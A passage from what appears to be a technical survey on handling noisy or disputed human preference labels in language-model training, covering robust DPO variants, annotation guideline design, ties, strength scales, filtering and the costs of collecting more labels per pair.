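with α and γ setting the balance. The first term is the probability that the model gives to the opposite choice. For any pair, its values under the two possible labels add up to 1, so random flips below 50% rescale it without changing which model minimizes it. Its gradient weight, σ(margin) · σ(−margin), is largest at a margin of 0 and falls off on both sides. At a margin of −3 it is 0.05, compared with 0.95 for DPO.

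This tolerance has two drawbacks. The bounded term alone is lowest when the margin is infinite in favor of the response the majority prefers, even if the majority is 51%. It also gives little weight to correct labels that the model hasn't learned yet, because these look the same as flipped ones. The DPO term partly corrects both problems but brings back some of the sensitivity to noise.

### Soft labels from vote shares

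If several people judged each pair, the loss can use p̂, the share who chose the response recorded as preferred. In cDPO, 1 − p̂ can replace ε. The margin then settles where the model's predicted probability for that response equals p̂. For a 6–4 vote, the margin is log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* instead multiplies the margin by the lead:

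GDPO loss = −log σ((2p̂ − 1) · margin)

At a margin of 0, a 6–4 vote has a weight of 0.10 under both losses. At a margin of 1, the cDPO weight is −0.13, which reduces the margin, while the GDPO weight is still 0.09. GDPO therefore treats a close vote as weak evidence for the winner rather than as a proportion to match. A tied vote has no effect under GDPO.

Of the three losses, cDPO was the best at predicting which response was better, but models trained with GDPO wrote better responses. On a planning task, GDPO's plans beat a larger model's 85.5% of the time, compared with 83.2% for DPO's and 76.0% for cDPO's. The paper's explanation is that matching proportions can leave a mediocre response as the model's most likely one. But the experiment doesn't show how GDPO handles human disagreement, because the vote shares were probabilities from PaLM 2-L, a Google model, and a version of the same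 model judged the results.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that the vote share may be somewhat wrong. Their method, DPO-PRO, moves the share q against the model's current ranking by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ sets the degree of caution. With ρ at 0.1, a share of 90% becomes 80.5% if the model favors the winner, so the margin settles at 1.42 instead of 2.20. A share of 60% becomes 44.5% if the model favors the winner and 75.5% if it favors the loser. The margin therefore settles at zero, and the model learns no preference from the pair.

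Neither GDPO nor DPO-PRO helps with the usual preference file, which has a single label per pair. The vote share is then 100%, and both methods reduce exactly to plain DPO.

### Estimating how likely each label is to be wrong

Other methods try to infer which labels are wrong during training. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. If the label has a flip rate of ε, the probability of seeing it is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and the loss is

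−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

With ε at 0.2 and a margin of −3, the gradient weight is 0.12, compared with 0.95 for DPO. Like rDPO, this loss recovers the clean margins when ε is correct, but unlike rDPO, it cannot decrease indefinitely on a memorized pair. The methods below differ in what they allow ε to depend on.

In RE-PO, by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, it depends on the annotator. Each annotator has a reliability η, which starts at 0.9. At each step, the method calculates the probability that a label is correct:

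pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Suppose the model gives a recorded choice a probability of 20%. The label is then 69% likely to be correct if η, the annotator's estimated reliability, is 0.9, but only 27% likely if η is 0.6. These probabilities determine how much weight goes to the loss on the label and how much to the loss on its reverse, and the annotator's η moves towards the average of these probabilities. Cao and colleagues prove that η converges to the true reliability if the model's predictions are already perfectly calibrated.

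On MultiPref, where the training data identify 227 annotators, RE-PO raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, from 36.7% with DPO to 41.1%, and Mistral-7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. Gains were similar or larger on data without annotator identities, where the method can only estimate one reliability for the whole dataset (40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B and 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B). The gains may therefore not come from knowing who wrote each label. The largest gain also depended on tuning, since Mistral-7B reached only about 31% with a starting η of 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead of 0.9.

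*When Human Preferences Flip* proposes FA-DPO, in which the flip rate ε varies from pair to pair. A logistic regression predicts ε from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and the model's scores for them. Training alternates between the regression and the language model. If the predicted flip rate for a pair exceeds one half, the language model's update reverses direction.

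The test used flips that depended on such features. On HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with better preferred responses, flipping 10% of labels cut DPO's win rate over the starting model from 87.0% to 34.1%, while FA-DPO's stayed at 88.9%. With 40% flipped, FA-DPO won 78.6% of the time and DPO won 26.9%. These flips were much more damaging than random ones, probably because they reversed nearly every label in some regions of the data, so averaging over the labels there could not recover the correct preference.

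The researchers generated the flips with the same kind of logistic model that FA-DPO fits, which makes its success less surprising. Without added flips, FA-DPO did about as well as DPO (66.9% against 67.0% on UltraFeedback, and 88.7% against 87.0% on HH_Golden).

### PLC-DPO

PLC-DPO, published in August 2026 by Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, uses only the model's margins. After a warm-up with plain DPO, each training step works as follows:

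1. Compute the DPO margin for each pair in the batch, subtract the running average and divide by the running standard deviation. Call the result z.
2. Turn z into three weights that add up to 1, for the label being correct ("clean"), reversed ("flip") or uninformative ("tie"). A high z favors clean, a low z favors flip, and the tie weight is highest relative to the others near zero.
3. Combine three losses in those proportions: the DPO loss, the DPO loss on the reversed label, and a loss that shrinks the margin towards zero.
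4. Mix the result with the plain DPO loss, relying on it more when one of the three weights clearly dominates.

Suppose a pair's margin and z are both −1, and every setting is neutral. The weights are 11% clean, 79% flip and 11% tie. After mixing, the gradient weight is 0.20 instead of DPO's 0.73, so the pair still moves the model towards the recorded label, but much less.

Cho and colleagues flipped 5% to 30% of the labels and compared PLC-DPO with a DPO model trained on clean labels. On the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, PLC-DPO's win rate was 66.9%, 65.6%, 71.3% and 61.9% as flips increased. Its win rate was also 66.9% without any flips, so correcting them is not the main reason for its advantage. Comparisons on two other datasets are more informative because DPO was trained on the same flipped labels as PLC-DPO. PLC-DPO's win rates on these datasets were 50.0% and 50.9% with no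 added flips, and 72.3% and 69.5% with 30% of labels flipped.

The tie weight varied only slightly with human disagreement. On MultiPref, it averaged 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for split pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. Cho and colleagues warn that the weights guide training but do not show whether a label is right or wrong.

### Reliability-weighted DPO

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2026) gives each pair its own reliability w, which is 1 − ε in the likelihood above. With a free parameter for every label, training could discount any label the model fits poorly, so a penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction clearly contradicts the label.

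The method first trains a model with plain DPO. It then standardizes each margin by dividing it by a robust estimate of the standard deviation, without subtracting the average, and lowers w for pairs whose standardized margin is below a cutoff, which was −0.85 in the language-model experiment. On the first pass, a standardized margin of −1 gives a w of 0.91 and a margin of −3 gives 0.60, which is equivalent to assuming a 40% flip rate for that pair. Training then continues with the new values of w, and the method alternates between training and updating w. The method can lower w to 0, which reverses a label, but the settings for the language model kept it above ½.

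The experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for two passes over 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons. A reward model compared the responses with those of a DPO model trained on clean labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good. Both rDPO and cDPO received the true flip rate.

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
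| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

The newer methods hold steady while DPO loses 15 points. A likely explanation is that they reduce the influence of any label that the model contradicts, which limits memorization over two passes whether or not the label is wrong. They can't have held steady mainly by finding the flipped labels. Reliability-weighted DPO lowered the weight of only 30 to 31% of the flipped pairs, along with 11 to 13% of the others, and PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped.

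### What one label per pair cannot reveal

Suppose 68% of the recorded labels on some kind of pair favor A. It could be that 68% of people prefer A and the flip rate is zero, that 80% prefer A and the flip rate is 20%, or that everyone prefers A and the flip rate is 32%. All three cases produce the same data, so we cannot determine the flip rate from the labels alone, however many pairs of this kind we collect.

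Judging whether a single label is wrong is harder still, even for a method that is given the share of careful annotators who would choose each response. If the flip rate is 16% and 73% of careful annotators would choose A, a recorded label of B has only a 34% chance of being a slip. Otherwise, it is the honest choice of someone in the minority. If 95% would choose A, the chance of a slip rises to 78%. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves a general version of this limit. To identify every flipped label among n pairs, a method needs margins of roughly log n, or about 10 for 20,000 pairs, and nearly everyone would agree on pairs with margins that large.

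A wrong label, a hard pair and a minority view can look the same, so each method needs an outside assumption to tell them apart.

| Method | Assumption | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO | Every label is equally likely to be wrong | Annotators slip more often on long responses |
| RE-PO | The model is calibrated, so an annotator who often contradicts it is unreliable | An annotator has consistent but unusual taste |
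| FA-DPO | Slips follow length, text probability and model scores | Careful annotators dislike long answers for good reasons |
| PLC-DPO and reliability-weighted DPO | A label that the model strongly contradicts is probably wrong | The model has not yet learned a subtle distinction |
| Qu and colleagues' method | Good weights make the model's judgments stable when a prompt is reworded | The model makes the same mistake on both wordings |

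Qu and colleagues reword prompts by translating them into Chinese and back, then learn weights for the training pairs that keep the model's judgments consistent. With 20% of labels flipped on Reddit summaries, correct pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. With 40% flipped on HH-RLHF, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished correct pairs from flipped ones.

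Down-weighting can also make a model underestimate how common a minority preference is. Suppose 30% of annotators always prefer the shorter of two summaries and the rest prefer the longer one. Plain DPO learns a margin of 0.85 for the longer summary, which matches the 70–30 split. If a method halves the weight of the minority's labels because they contradict the model, the margin rises to 1.54 and the predicted minority falls to 18%. Those labels then contradict the model even more strongly. The MultiPref annotators that RE-PO rated as unreliable could be careless, or they could have a consistent minority preference like this one. The experiment did not test which.

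Most tests avoid this problem by flipping labels at random. Random flips are easier to handle than real disagreement because they are wrong by construction and average out across similar pairs. In simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, the method's results depended heavily on the kind of flip. When only clear-cut pairs had flipped labels, it found 95% of the flips, and 91% of the labels it flagged were truly flipped. It also reduced the error in the estimated preference direction, which determines how responses rank, from 8.6 degrees to 5.3.

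With random flips on all pairs, the error in direction was 22 degrees for both DPO and the new method, compared with 9 degrees when every label was corrected. With flips that depended on an irrelevant feature, the new method reduced the error only from 34 degrees to 32. In both cases, it restored the size of the margins much more than the order of the responses.

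## Defining the annotation task more tightly

The training file records only each annotator's choice, so a corrected loss can't reliably distinguish a surprising label that is a mistake from one that reflects a minority view. Asking annotators a clearer question can prevent some disagreements, though how many depends on what causes them.

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) scored the pairs in HH-RLHF with eight highly ranked reward models. All eight agreed with the recorded label on 37% of pairs, and none did on 7%. The researchers then had three people relabel each of 160 pairs drawn from across this range of agreement. These annotators could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad", and they explained every answer. As in Anthropic's original project, they received no strict definition of "helpful" or "harmless".

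The researchers read the explanations and assigned a cause to each problem pair. The first column of figures covers pairs where all eight reward models and the new majority contradicted the original label.

| Cause | Original label opposed by everyone | Both responses bad | New annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the original annotator | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Subjective request | 6% | 0% | 28% |
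| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both responses | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Two-thirds of the new annotators' disagreements came from different criteria or thresholds, and better guidelines could settle many of those. Another 28% came from requests such as travel tips, where one response suggests shopping, the other suggests a zoo, and only the user knows which is better. These shares are rough because they rest on a small sample and the researchers' own reading of the explanations. Leaving the criteria undefined also made disputes about them more likely.

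Yeh and colleagues used these causes to design Source-Aware Cleaning, an automatic method for cleaning the existing dataset. With GPT-4 as judge, a Llama-3-8B model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original data. This was a better result than any of ten other cleaning methods achieved, though counting ties as successes makes the figure look better. The designer of a new dataset can address the causes of disagreement earlier, when defining the annotation task, with a different choice for each cause.

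| Design choice | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| Defining "better" and ranking the criteria | Different readings of the question |
| Saying whose needs count | Different tastes, by having everyone judge for the same person |
| Worked borderline cases | Different thresholds |
| Separate ratings for each criterion | Nothing directly, but they show whether annotators saw different things or weighed them differently |
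| Ties and strength scales | Forced choices by people with no settled view |
| Written reasons | Slips and misreadings, which the designer can then spot |
| Training on practice pairs | Misreadings and slips |
| Revising the guidelines after disputes | Gaps in the criteria |

### What "better" means, and for whom

Projects define quality in very different ways. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites a review that found over 200 variations in the terms used in guidelines for judging generated text. Naming the criteria is also not enough, because they can conflict, as when one response is clearer and the other is more accurate.

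Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, published unusually detailed guidelines for an Nvidia dataset of direct comparisons. They rank four criteria, and a higher one takes priority over those below it:

1. Following instructions, including implied ones and any format the user asked for.
2. Correctness. Annotators search the internet when unsure. A response that challenges a false premise, or admits uncertainty when a question has no definite answer, ranks higher.
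3. Formatting, when the user didn't ask for a particular format.
4. Clarity, with a penalty for irrelevant length.

The ranking settles whether a clear but wrong answer beats a dense but correct one, but it leaves other disputes open. The second rule treats an incomplete answer as less correct, and the fourth penalizes extra material, so two careful annotators can still disagree about whether a paragraph is needed to complete the answer or is extra.

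The task designer also has to say whose needs count. Annotators can judge by their own taste, by the needs of the person who wrote the prompt, or by those of a typical user. Suppose a prompt asks for things to do in a city without mentioning children or money, and one response suggests a zoo while another suggests a shopping trip. An annotator who dislikes zoos would reject the zoo when judging by personal taste, but should treat the two responses as equally good when judging for the prompt's writer.

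### A vague instruction rewritten

Suppose a user asks, "Can I freeze cooked rice?" The short response is "Yes. Cool it within an hour, freeze it in a sealed container, and reheat it until it is steaming hot." The long response gives the same steps in 250 words, along with the varieties that freeze best and five recipes. If the instruction is "pick the more helpful response", one annotator will follow it by choosing the long response because it contains more, and another by choosing the short one because it answers at once.

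A tighter version might read as follows.

Annotators should judge the two responses on behalf of the person who wrote the prompt, using only what the prompt reveals about that person. They should work through a list of questions in order and stop at the first one that separates the responses.

1. Does one response do more of what the prompt asks?
2. Does one say something false, or leave out something that the user needs to avoid harm? Look up anything you are unsure of.
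3. Would the user of one response have to ask again before acting on it?
4. Does one take clearly less time to read?

Annotators record the number of the question that decided the comparison. If it was question 4, they mark the preferred response as only slightly better. If no question separates the two responses, they mark a tie.

| Variation | "Pick the more helpful response" | Tighter instruction |
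|---|---|---|
| Both responses as above | Annotators split over length | Short response, slightly better (question 4) |
| The short response omits quick cooling, which prevents food poisoning | Some annotators don't notice and choose the short one | Long response (question 2) |
| The short response says to use "a suitable container" but not what kind | Most choose the long one, some like the directness | Long response (question 3) |
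| The user also asks for recipes, and only the long response has any | Most choose the long one | Long response (question 1) |

Length was one of the most common differences in the split pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined, so a rule like question 4 could raise agreement noticeably. However, it would do so by requiring annotators who like background information to vote against responses that include it, without changing anyone's preferences.

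### Worked cases, training and revision

Annotators can still apply different thresholds to words such as "clearly", and worked examples reduce that variation. In one example from Wang and colleagues' guidelines, a user asks for a list marked with lowercase letters starting from "d". One response uses capitals and gets facts about respiration wrong, so the other is labeled "much better". In another example, both responses give the wrong time in Singapore, so the correct label is that neither is valid.

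The worked example for the middle strength, "better", is less useful. It compares two similar paragraphs on renewable energy, and the only reason given for the rating is that the first could be considered better because it has additional information. Under the written rules, that seems closer to "slightly better". A worked example near a boundary helps only if its explanation includes the rule that decided the rating.

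Training annotators usually means having them label practice pairs and discuss their disagreements. In Stiennon et al.'s study, researchers agreed on nearly all the comparisons they had discussed. This doesn't show that discussion would improve agreement on other pairs, because the researchers had already heard each other's reasons for these. Choosing annotators carefully doesn't guarantee agreement either. In Ouyang et al.'s study at OpenAI, the unscreened annotators agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened ones.

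To revise guidelines, a designer can have several people label each pair in a pilot, then read the disputed pairs and sort the disputes by cause. Only disputes caused by an unclear rule call for a new rule or worked case. The designer should then test the revised wording on fresh pairs, with annotators who did not take part in the discussion. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the test needs about 140 pairs under each wording if agreement rises from 65% to 80%, and about 1,400 if it rises only to 70%. A small pilot therefore can't show whether a minor edit helped.

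### Ratings, comparisons and separate criteria

People may agree on which of two items is better even if they use a rating scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 Chinese paintings in three categories. Five experts per category rated each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They also compared the paintings in pairs, with ties allowed.

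The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. These values correspond to average correlations of about 0.74 and 0.62 between two experts' rankings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the advantage tended to be larger for subjective qualities.

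Each expert made 612 comparisons per quality but only 50 ratings, so errors were more likely to average out in the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgments was equalized. Judging a painting differs from judging a chatbot's answer, but they also cite a machine translation study in which annotators agreed more when they compared translations side by side than when they marked errors in one text at a time.

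Wang and colleagues' data offer some evidence on chatbot responses, because annotators rated both responses and then compared them. When the two had equal helpfulness ratings, the combined comparison still favored one 45.5% of the time. Before any filtering, the weighted kappa for the comparisons was 0.489. For the same project, Zhang and colleagues got a kappa of 0.389 from differences between the ratings. The two scales had different steps and only one allowed ties, so the gap isn't a clean measure of the benefit of comparing responses directly.

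Rating each criterion separately helps a designer see why annotators disagree. If two annotators both rate A as more accurate and B as clearer, but choose different winners, they disagree about which criterion matters more rather than about the text. The extra criteria did not improve reward models trained on HelpSteer2. A model trained to predict all five ratings scored 92.4% on RewardBench, and one trained to predict helpfulness alone scored 93.0%.

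### Ties

Nvidia's annotators had to prefer one response unless neither was valid. Wang and colleagues wanted this rule to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look harder for small differences. Some annotators still wrote that the responses were equal. Annotators who see no difference have to choose on some other basis, such as the order on the screen. The second response won 41.6% of the comparisons and the first 36.5%. However, the second also tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, so the gap may instead exist because stronger models produced the second response more often.

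Yeh and colleagues split ties into "both are good" and "both are bad". Annotators often chose "both are bad" for pairs about harmlessness. If they had been forced to pick a winner in such a pair, the dataset would have recorded what looks like an endorsement of a harmful response.

Tied pairs may be useful for training too. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) convert each annotator's answer to a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for "better", 0.5 for "same" and 0 for "worse". The loss treats this number as the share of people who prefer the first response, so a tie pulls the difference between the two responses' rewards towards zero.

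Suppose 80% of people would choose A over B if they had to pick one. With a two-way choice, 80% of labels are 1 and the rest are 0, so the variance is 0.16. With ties allowed, 60% of the labels could be 1 and 40% could be 0.5. The average is still 0.8, but the variance is only 0.06, so estimating the share with the same precision takes about 38% as many labels.

This depends on the paper's main assumption, that the average label equals the true share whichever scale people use. Annotators who choose "same" to save effort would violate it. In the paper's experiments, finer scales produced more accurate reward models, and replacing some untied pairs with tied ones also helped.

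### Strength scales

Developers often collect the strength of a preference and then discard much of that information. According to Liu and colleagues, annotators for Meta's Llama 3 chose among four strengths, but the developers merged the top two and discarded all pairs with the bottom two. Part of the difficulty is that nobody has told annotators what "slightly better" means. Liu and colleagues suggest defining it to mean that 75% of people would prefer that response. This gives the label a definite value of 0.75, but it also changes the task from stating a preference to predicting other people's.

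Wang and colleagues defined preference strength by the type of difference instead. "Slightly better" applies only when the responses are equally correct and follow instructions equally well. "Much better" applies when only one of them is correct. If everything else is equal, the shorter response is slightly better.

A third option, used in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, is to learn from the data how large a score gap annotators require before they use each strength. A consistent bias in how annotators use the scale then does fairly little harm. When the researchers shifted all the strength labels by one level, the reward model's average on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. The strengths were hard to predict. On 448 held-out pairs, the model chose the correct level out of seven 29.7% of the time and was within one level 72.5% of the time,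 while guessing would achieve about 14% and 40%.

Results differ on how best to use preference strength in training. Wang and colleagues multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to strength, which raised the RewardBench score from 91.5% to 92.7%. Requiring a larger margin for stronger preferences had no effect in their tests. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a Llama model trained on data from the same project scored 80.2% with the larger margins and 75.7% with the multiplied loss.

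A finer scale also gives annotators more ways to disagree. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, had two people judge whether an intervention had corrected a model's false statements in 25 cases. Kappa was 0.68 for a yes-or-no judgment and 0.54 for a five-level one, so they reported only the yes-or-no results. With 25 cases, the difference could be chance, but reporting the scale with higher agreement is sensible. A designer can collect five levels, check them on repeated items and merge the levels that annotators don't use consistently.

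### Written reasons

Annotators explained every comparison in HelpSteer2-Preference in writing, using about 100 words on average. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify what a sample of these explanations discussed. Helpfulness came up in 77.5%, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3% and verbosity in 23.6%. Only 5.9% mentioned style, such as friendliness or humor. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that annotators focused on substance, as instructed in the guidelines.

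It may also mean that annotators learned which reasons to write. Wu found that people sometimes gave fluent reasons for preferring a response they had rejected. Reasons are more reliable for catching visible mistakes, such as praising a citation that isn't there or applying a rule in the wrong order.

The written reasons did not help as training data. A model trained to write a reason and then choose scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for one trained only on the choice. Recording the number of the deciding rule, as in the rice example, would take much less work and still show which rule causes disputes.

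### Agreement gained by discarding pairs

The weighted kappa for HelpSteer2-Preference rose in two steps, and neither involved asking anyone a better question.

| Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All annotations, three to five people per pair | 0.489 |
| Closest three annotations kept, and pairs dropped if those differed by more than two points | 0.843 |
| Pairs with an average near zero also dropped | 0.878 |

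The scale ran from −3 to 3 without a zero. If four people gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three ratings would be −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so the pair would be removed. About 10% of pairs were removed this way. Another 22% had an average that rounded to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1. Together, the two filters removed about 30% of the pairs and left 7,118.

After the second filter, the remaining annotators are guaranteed to prefer the same response. Three answers within two points of each other can favor different responses only if they mix −1 and 1, and the average of such a mixture rounds to zero. The 0.878 therefore reflects only differences in how strongly the annotators prefer that response.

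If three people answered at random, only 28% of pairs would pass the first filter, but those pairs would still have a weighted kappa of about 0.8. Comparisons with other guidelines should therefore use 0.489, which Wang and colleagues call moderate.

Filtering may still produce a better training set, but it isn't evidence that annotators understood the task better. A designer who wants to claim they did should report agreement on all pairs, including those later dropped.

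### A test of guided annotation

The cleanest test of a guideline would give the same pairs to similar annotators under two sets of instructions. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, came fairly close while checking preference pairs from public datasets. The same annotators worked on three different sets of pairs, matched for type of task, objectivity and controversy. Each set had its own procedure:

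- On the first set, annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses.
- On the second, they also saw notes from a language model, which described the task, listed what a good response needed and gave a guideline for judging that particular pair.
- On the third, they followed a full protocol, with rules for each type of task. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code, but the final judgment was theirs.

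The researchers then trained a reward model on each set, starting from a model that averaged 71.0 on several benchmarks. The averages rose to 71.4, 72.1 and 74.2.

Before any checking, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 from unguided checking may therefore not be real, and the notes' further gain of 0.7 is barely larger than that difference. The full protocol's advantage is more convincing, but the protocol also added search and code execution, so much of the advantage probably came from catching factual and coding errors rather than from a better definition of quality. Practice may also have helped if the annotators did that set last. The experiment didn't measure agreement, so it can't show whether the notes made annotators agree more.

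Another result from the project suggests that discarding pairs can waste information. The full pipeline, which relied mostly on language models, set aside 14 million of 40 million pairs. Liu and colleagues reversed the labels on pairs from this pool and added them back, which raised their best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of those pairs had probably been labeled the wrong way round, because if most had been contested, the reversed labels should have been no better than the originals.

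### Training on pairs with high or low agreement

Gooding and Mansoor tested whether high-agreement pairs make better training data. They used the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, keeping those with more than one annotator. Of the pairs with 22 votes, one split 11 to 11 between two similar summaries, while another was unanimous. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the highest agreement, the lowest agreement, a balanced range of agreement, and a random selection. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen pairs.

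The balanced set produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set clearly produced the least accurate. When the researchers used the reward models to train a small summarizer, the balanced set again did best on word overlap with reference summaries. The high-agreement set brought no improvement on two of the three overlap measures. Gooding and Mansoor conclude that reward models learn superficial features from pairs with obvious winners, and that it is better to include pairs with a range of difficulty.

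The poor result for the low-agreement set is unsurprising, since the label on an 11–11 pair is random. The case against the high-agreement set is weaker because the test pairs were selected at random, so they resembled the balanced and random training sets more than the high-agreement one. The researchers also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Selecting pairs by agreement did no better than random selection on this measure, with an average correlation over the four qualities of 0.63 for the random set, 0.57 for both the balanced and the high-agreement sets, and 0.13 for the low-agreement set.

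These results come from one task and small training sets, but they give little reason to discard every pair on which people disagree. Dropping only the evenly split pairs makes more sense, if the developer already has enough votes to identify them.

### More labels per pair or more pairs

Those votes use up labels that could have gone to new pairs. Suppose a developer can collect 30,000 labels, two annotators agree 73% of the time, and all disagreement comes from independent mistakes that occur at the same rate on every pair. The last column treats a label with flip rate ε as worth (1 − 2ε)² of a clean one.

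| Plan | Pairs in the training file | Wrong labels | Equivalent number of clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 30,000 | 16% | 13,800 |
| Two labels per pair, disputed pairs dropped | 11,000 | 4% | 9,400 |
| Majority of three | 10,000 | 7% | 7,400 |
| Majority of five | 6,000 | 3% | 5,300 |

One label per pair is the best plan here, although it produces the most wrong labels and would look the worst on any measure of agreement. At 55% agreement, its advantage is smaller: it is equivalent to 3,000 clean labels, compared with 2,100 for a majority of three. Keeping the full vote counts instead of only the majority would also narrow the gap.

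The calculation treats new pairs as free, which is nearly true when language models write the responses and the prompts come from users. If experts have to write each prompt, taking the majority of three labels per pair is better once a new pair costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a label.

Some uses need several labels per pair, regardless of cost. A test set with majority labels has a higher noise ceiling than one with single labels. Measuring agreement takes at least two labels per pair on a sample of pairs, and finding out whether disagreements are concentrated on a few pairs takes four or five. A reasonable plan is to collect one label on most of the training pairs, two on perhaps a tenth of them to track agreement, and five on each test pair.

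### What higher agreement is worth

Suppose clearer criteria and worked examples raise agreement on two-way choices from 65% to 80%, with no pairs dropped. Since κ = 2A − 1, kappa doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The number of labels needed is proportional to 1/κ, which falls from 3.3 to 1.7. Detecting a tendency that would show up in 10,000 clean labels takes about 33,000 labels under the old instructions and 17,000 under the new ones.

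This saving assumes that the new instructions reduce slips and misreadings. Filtering out contested pairs could also raise agreement to 80%. If annotators were unanimous on 30% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, agreement would start at 65%, and the developer would have to discard half of all pairs to reach 80%. It would first have to pay several people to identify which pairs to discard. If the gain comes from the instructions, the developer can spend up to twice as much on each label, for slower reading, fact-checking or training, before the old instructions become cheaper.

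## When more agreement is the wrong goal

Clearer instructions save money only if they lead annotators to agree on what users want. Annotators can also agree because they share a bias, or because the instructions have replaced a hard question with an easier one.

Suppose a developer tells annotators to pick the response that would help the user more, and on every pair each annotator has an 80% chance of picking the one users want. To raise agreement, the developer instead tells them to pick the response that covers more. Annotators now pick the longer response 95% of the time, but users want the longer one on only 60% of pairs.

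| | "Which would help the user more?" | "Which covers more?" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two annotators | 68% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Labels that match what users want | 80% | 59% |

Training then widens the gap. A reward model trained on answers to the first question can average out most of the mistakes, while one trained on answers to the second learns to score longer responses higher and is right only about 60% of the time.

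Experts can share such a bias too. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 lawyers compare legal documents that a language model had written at three set levels of quality. The lawyers picked the higher-quality document 66.9% of the time. The better documents were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated weaker ones to reverse the difference in length, and returning lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length. Without that part, they would have picked the better document only about 56% of the time. The paper notes that good legal work may have to be long, so some of the preference for length could be justified.

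Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, found a related gap in medicine. Clinicians chose between two responses and rated both for harmlessness and accuracy. In about 5,200 comparisons, they rated the chosen response no higher than the rejected one for harmlessness 46% of the time, and for accuracy 39% of the time. Most of these were ties, so the choice had to depend on something else. Clinicians chose the response they had rated lower for harmlessness in only 4% of comparisons, and for accuracy in 2%, so they didn't prefer unsafe answers. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did, though completeness matters in medical advice. Still, even a unanimous vote between two equally safe responses would carry no information about safety.

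A shared bias is hard to detect from the labels. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that comparison rates alone cannot separate what annotators value from how closely they read and what they choose by default. If attention varies from pair to pair, a Bradley-Terry model can reverse the annotators' true ranking.

### Agreement among AI annotators

A developer can get high agreement cheaply by replacing people with language models. In *TaP*, six models and three doctoral students labeled the same 300 pairs.

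| Annotators compared | Average agreement | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 78.4% | 76.7% to 80.0% |
| A person and a model | 82.9% | 74.3% to 90.3% |
| Two models | 92.7% | 89.6% to 96.0% |

*TaP* concludes that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences, and the figures are consistent with that. If people and models made independent mistakes about the same correct answers, with the models making fewer, the flip-rate formula would predict 84.8% agreement between a person and a model. The actual figure is slightly lower, so the models may share mistakes with each other, but not with people, on about 3% of pairs. This estimate is rough, partly because people could also answer "tie".

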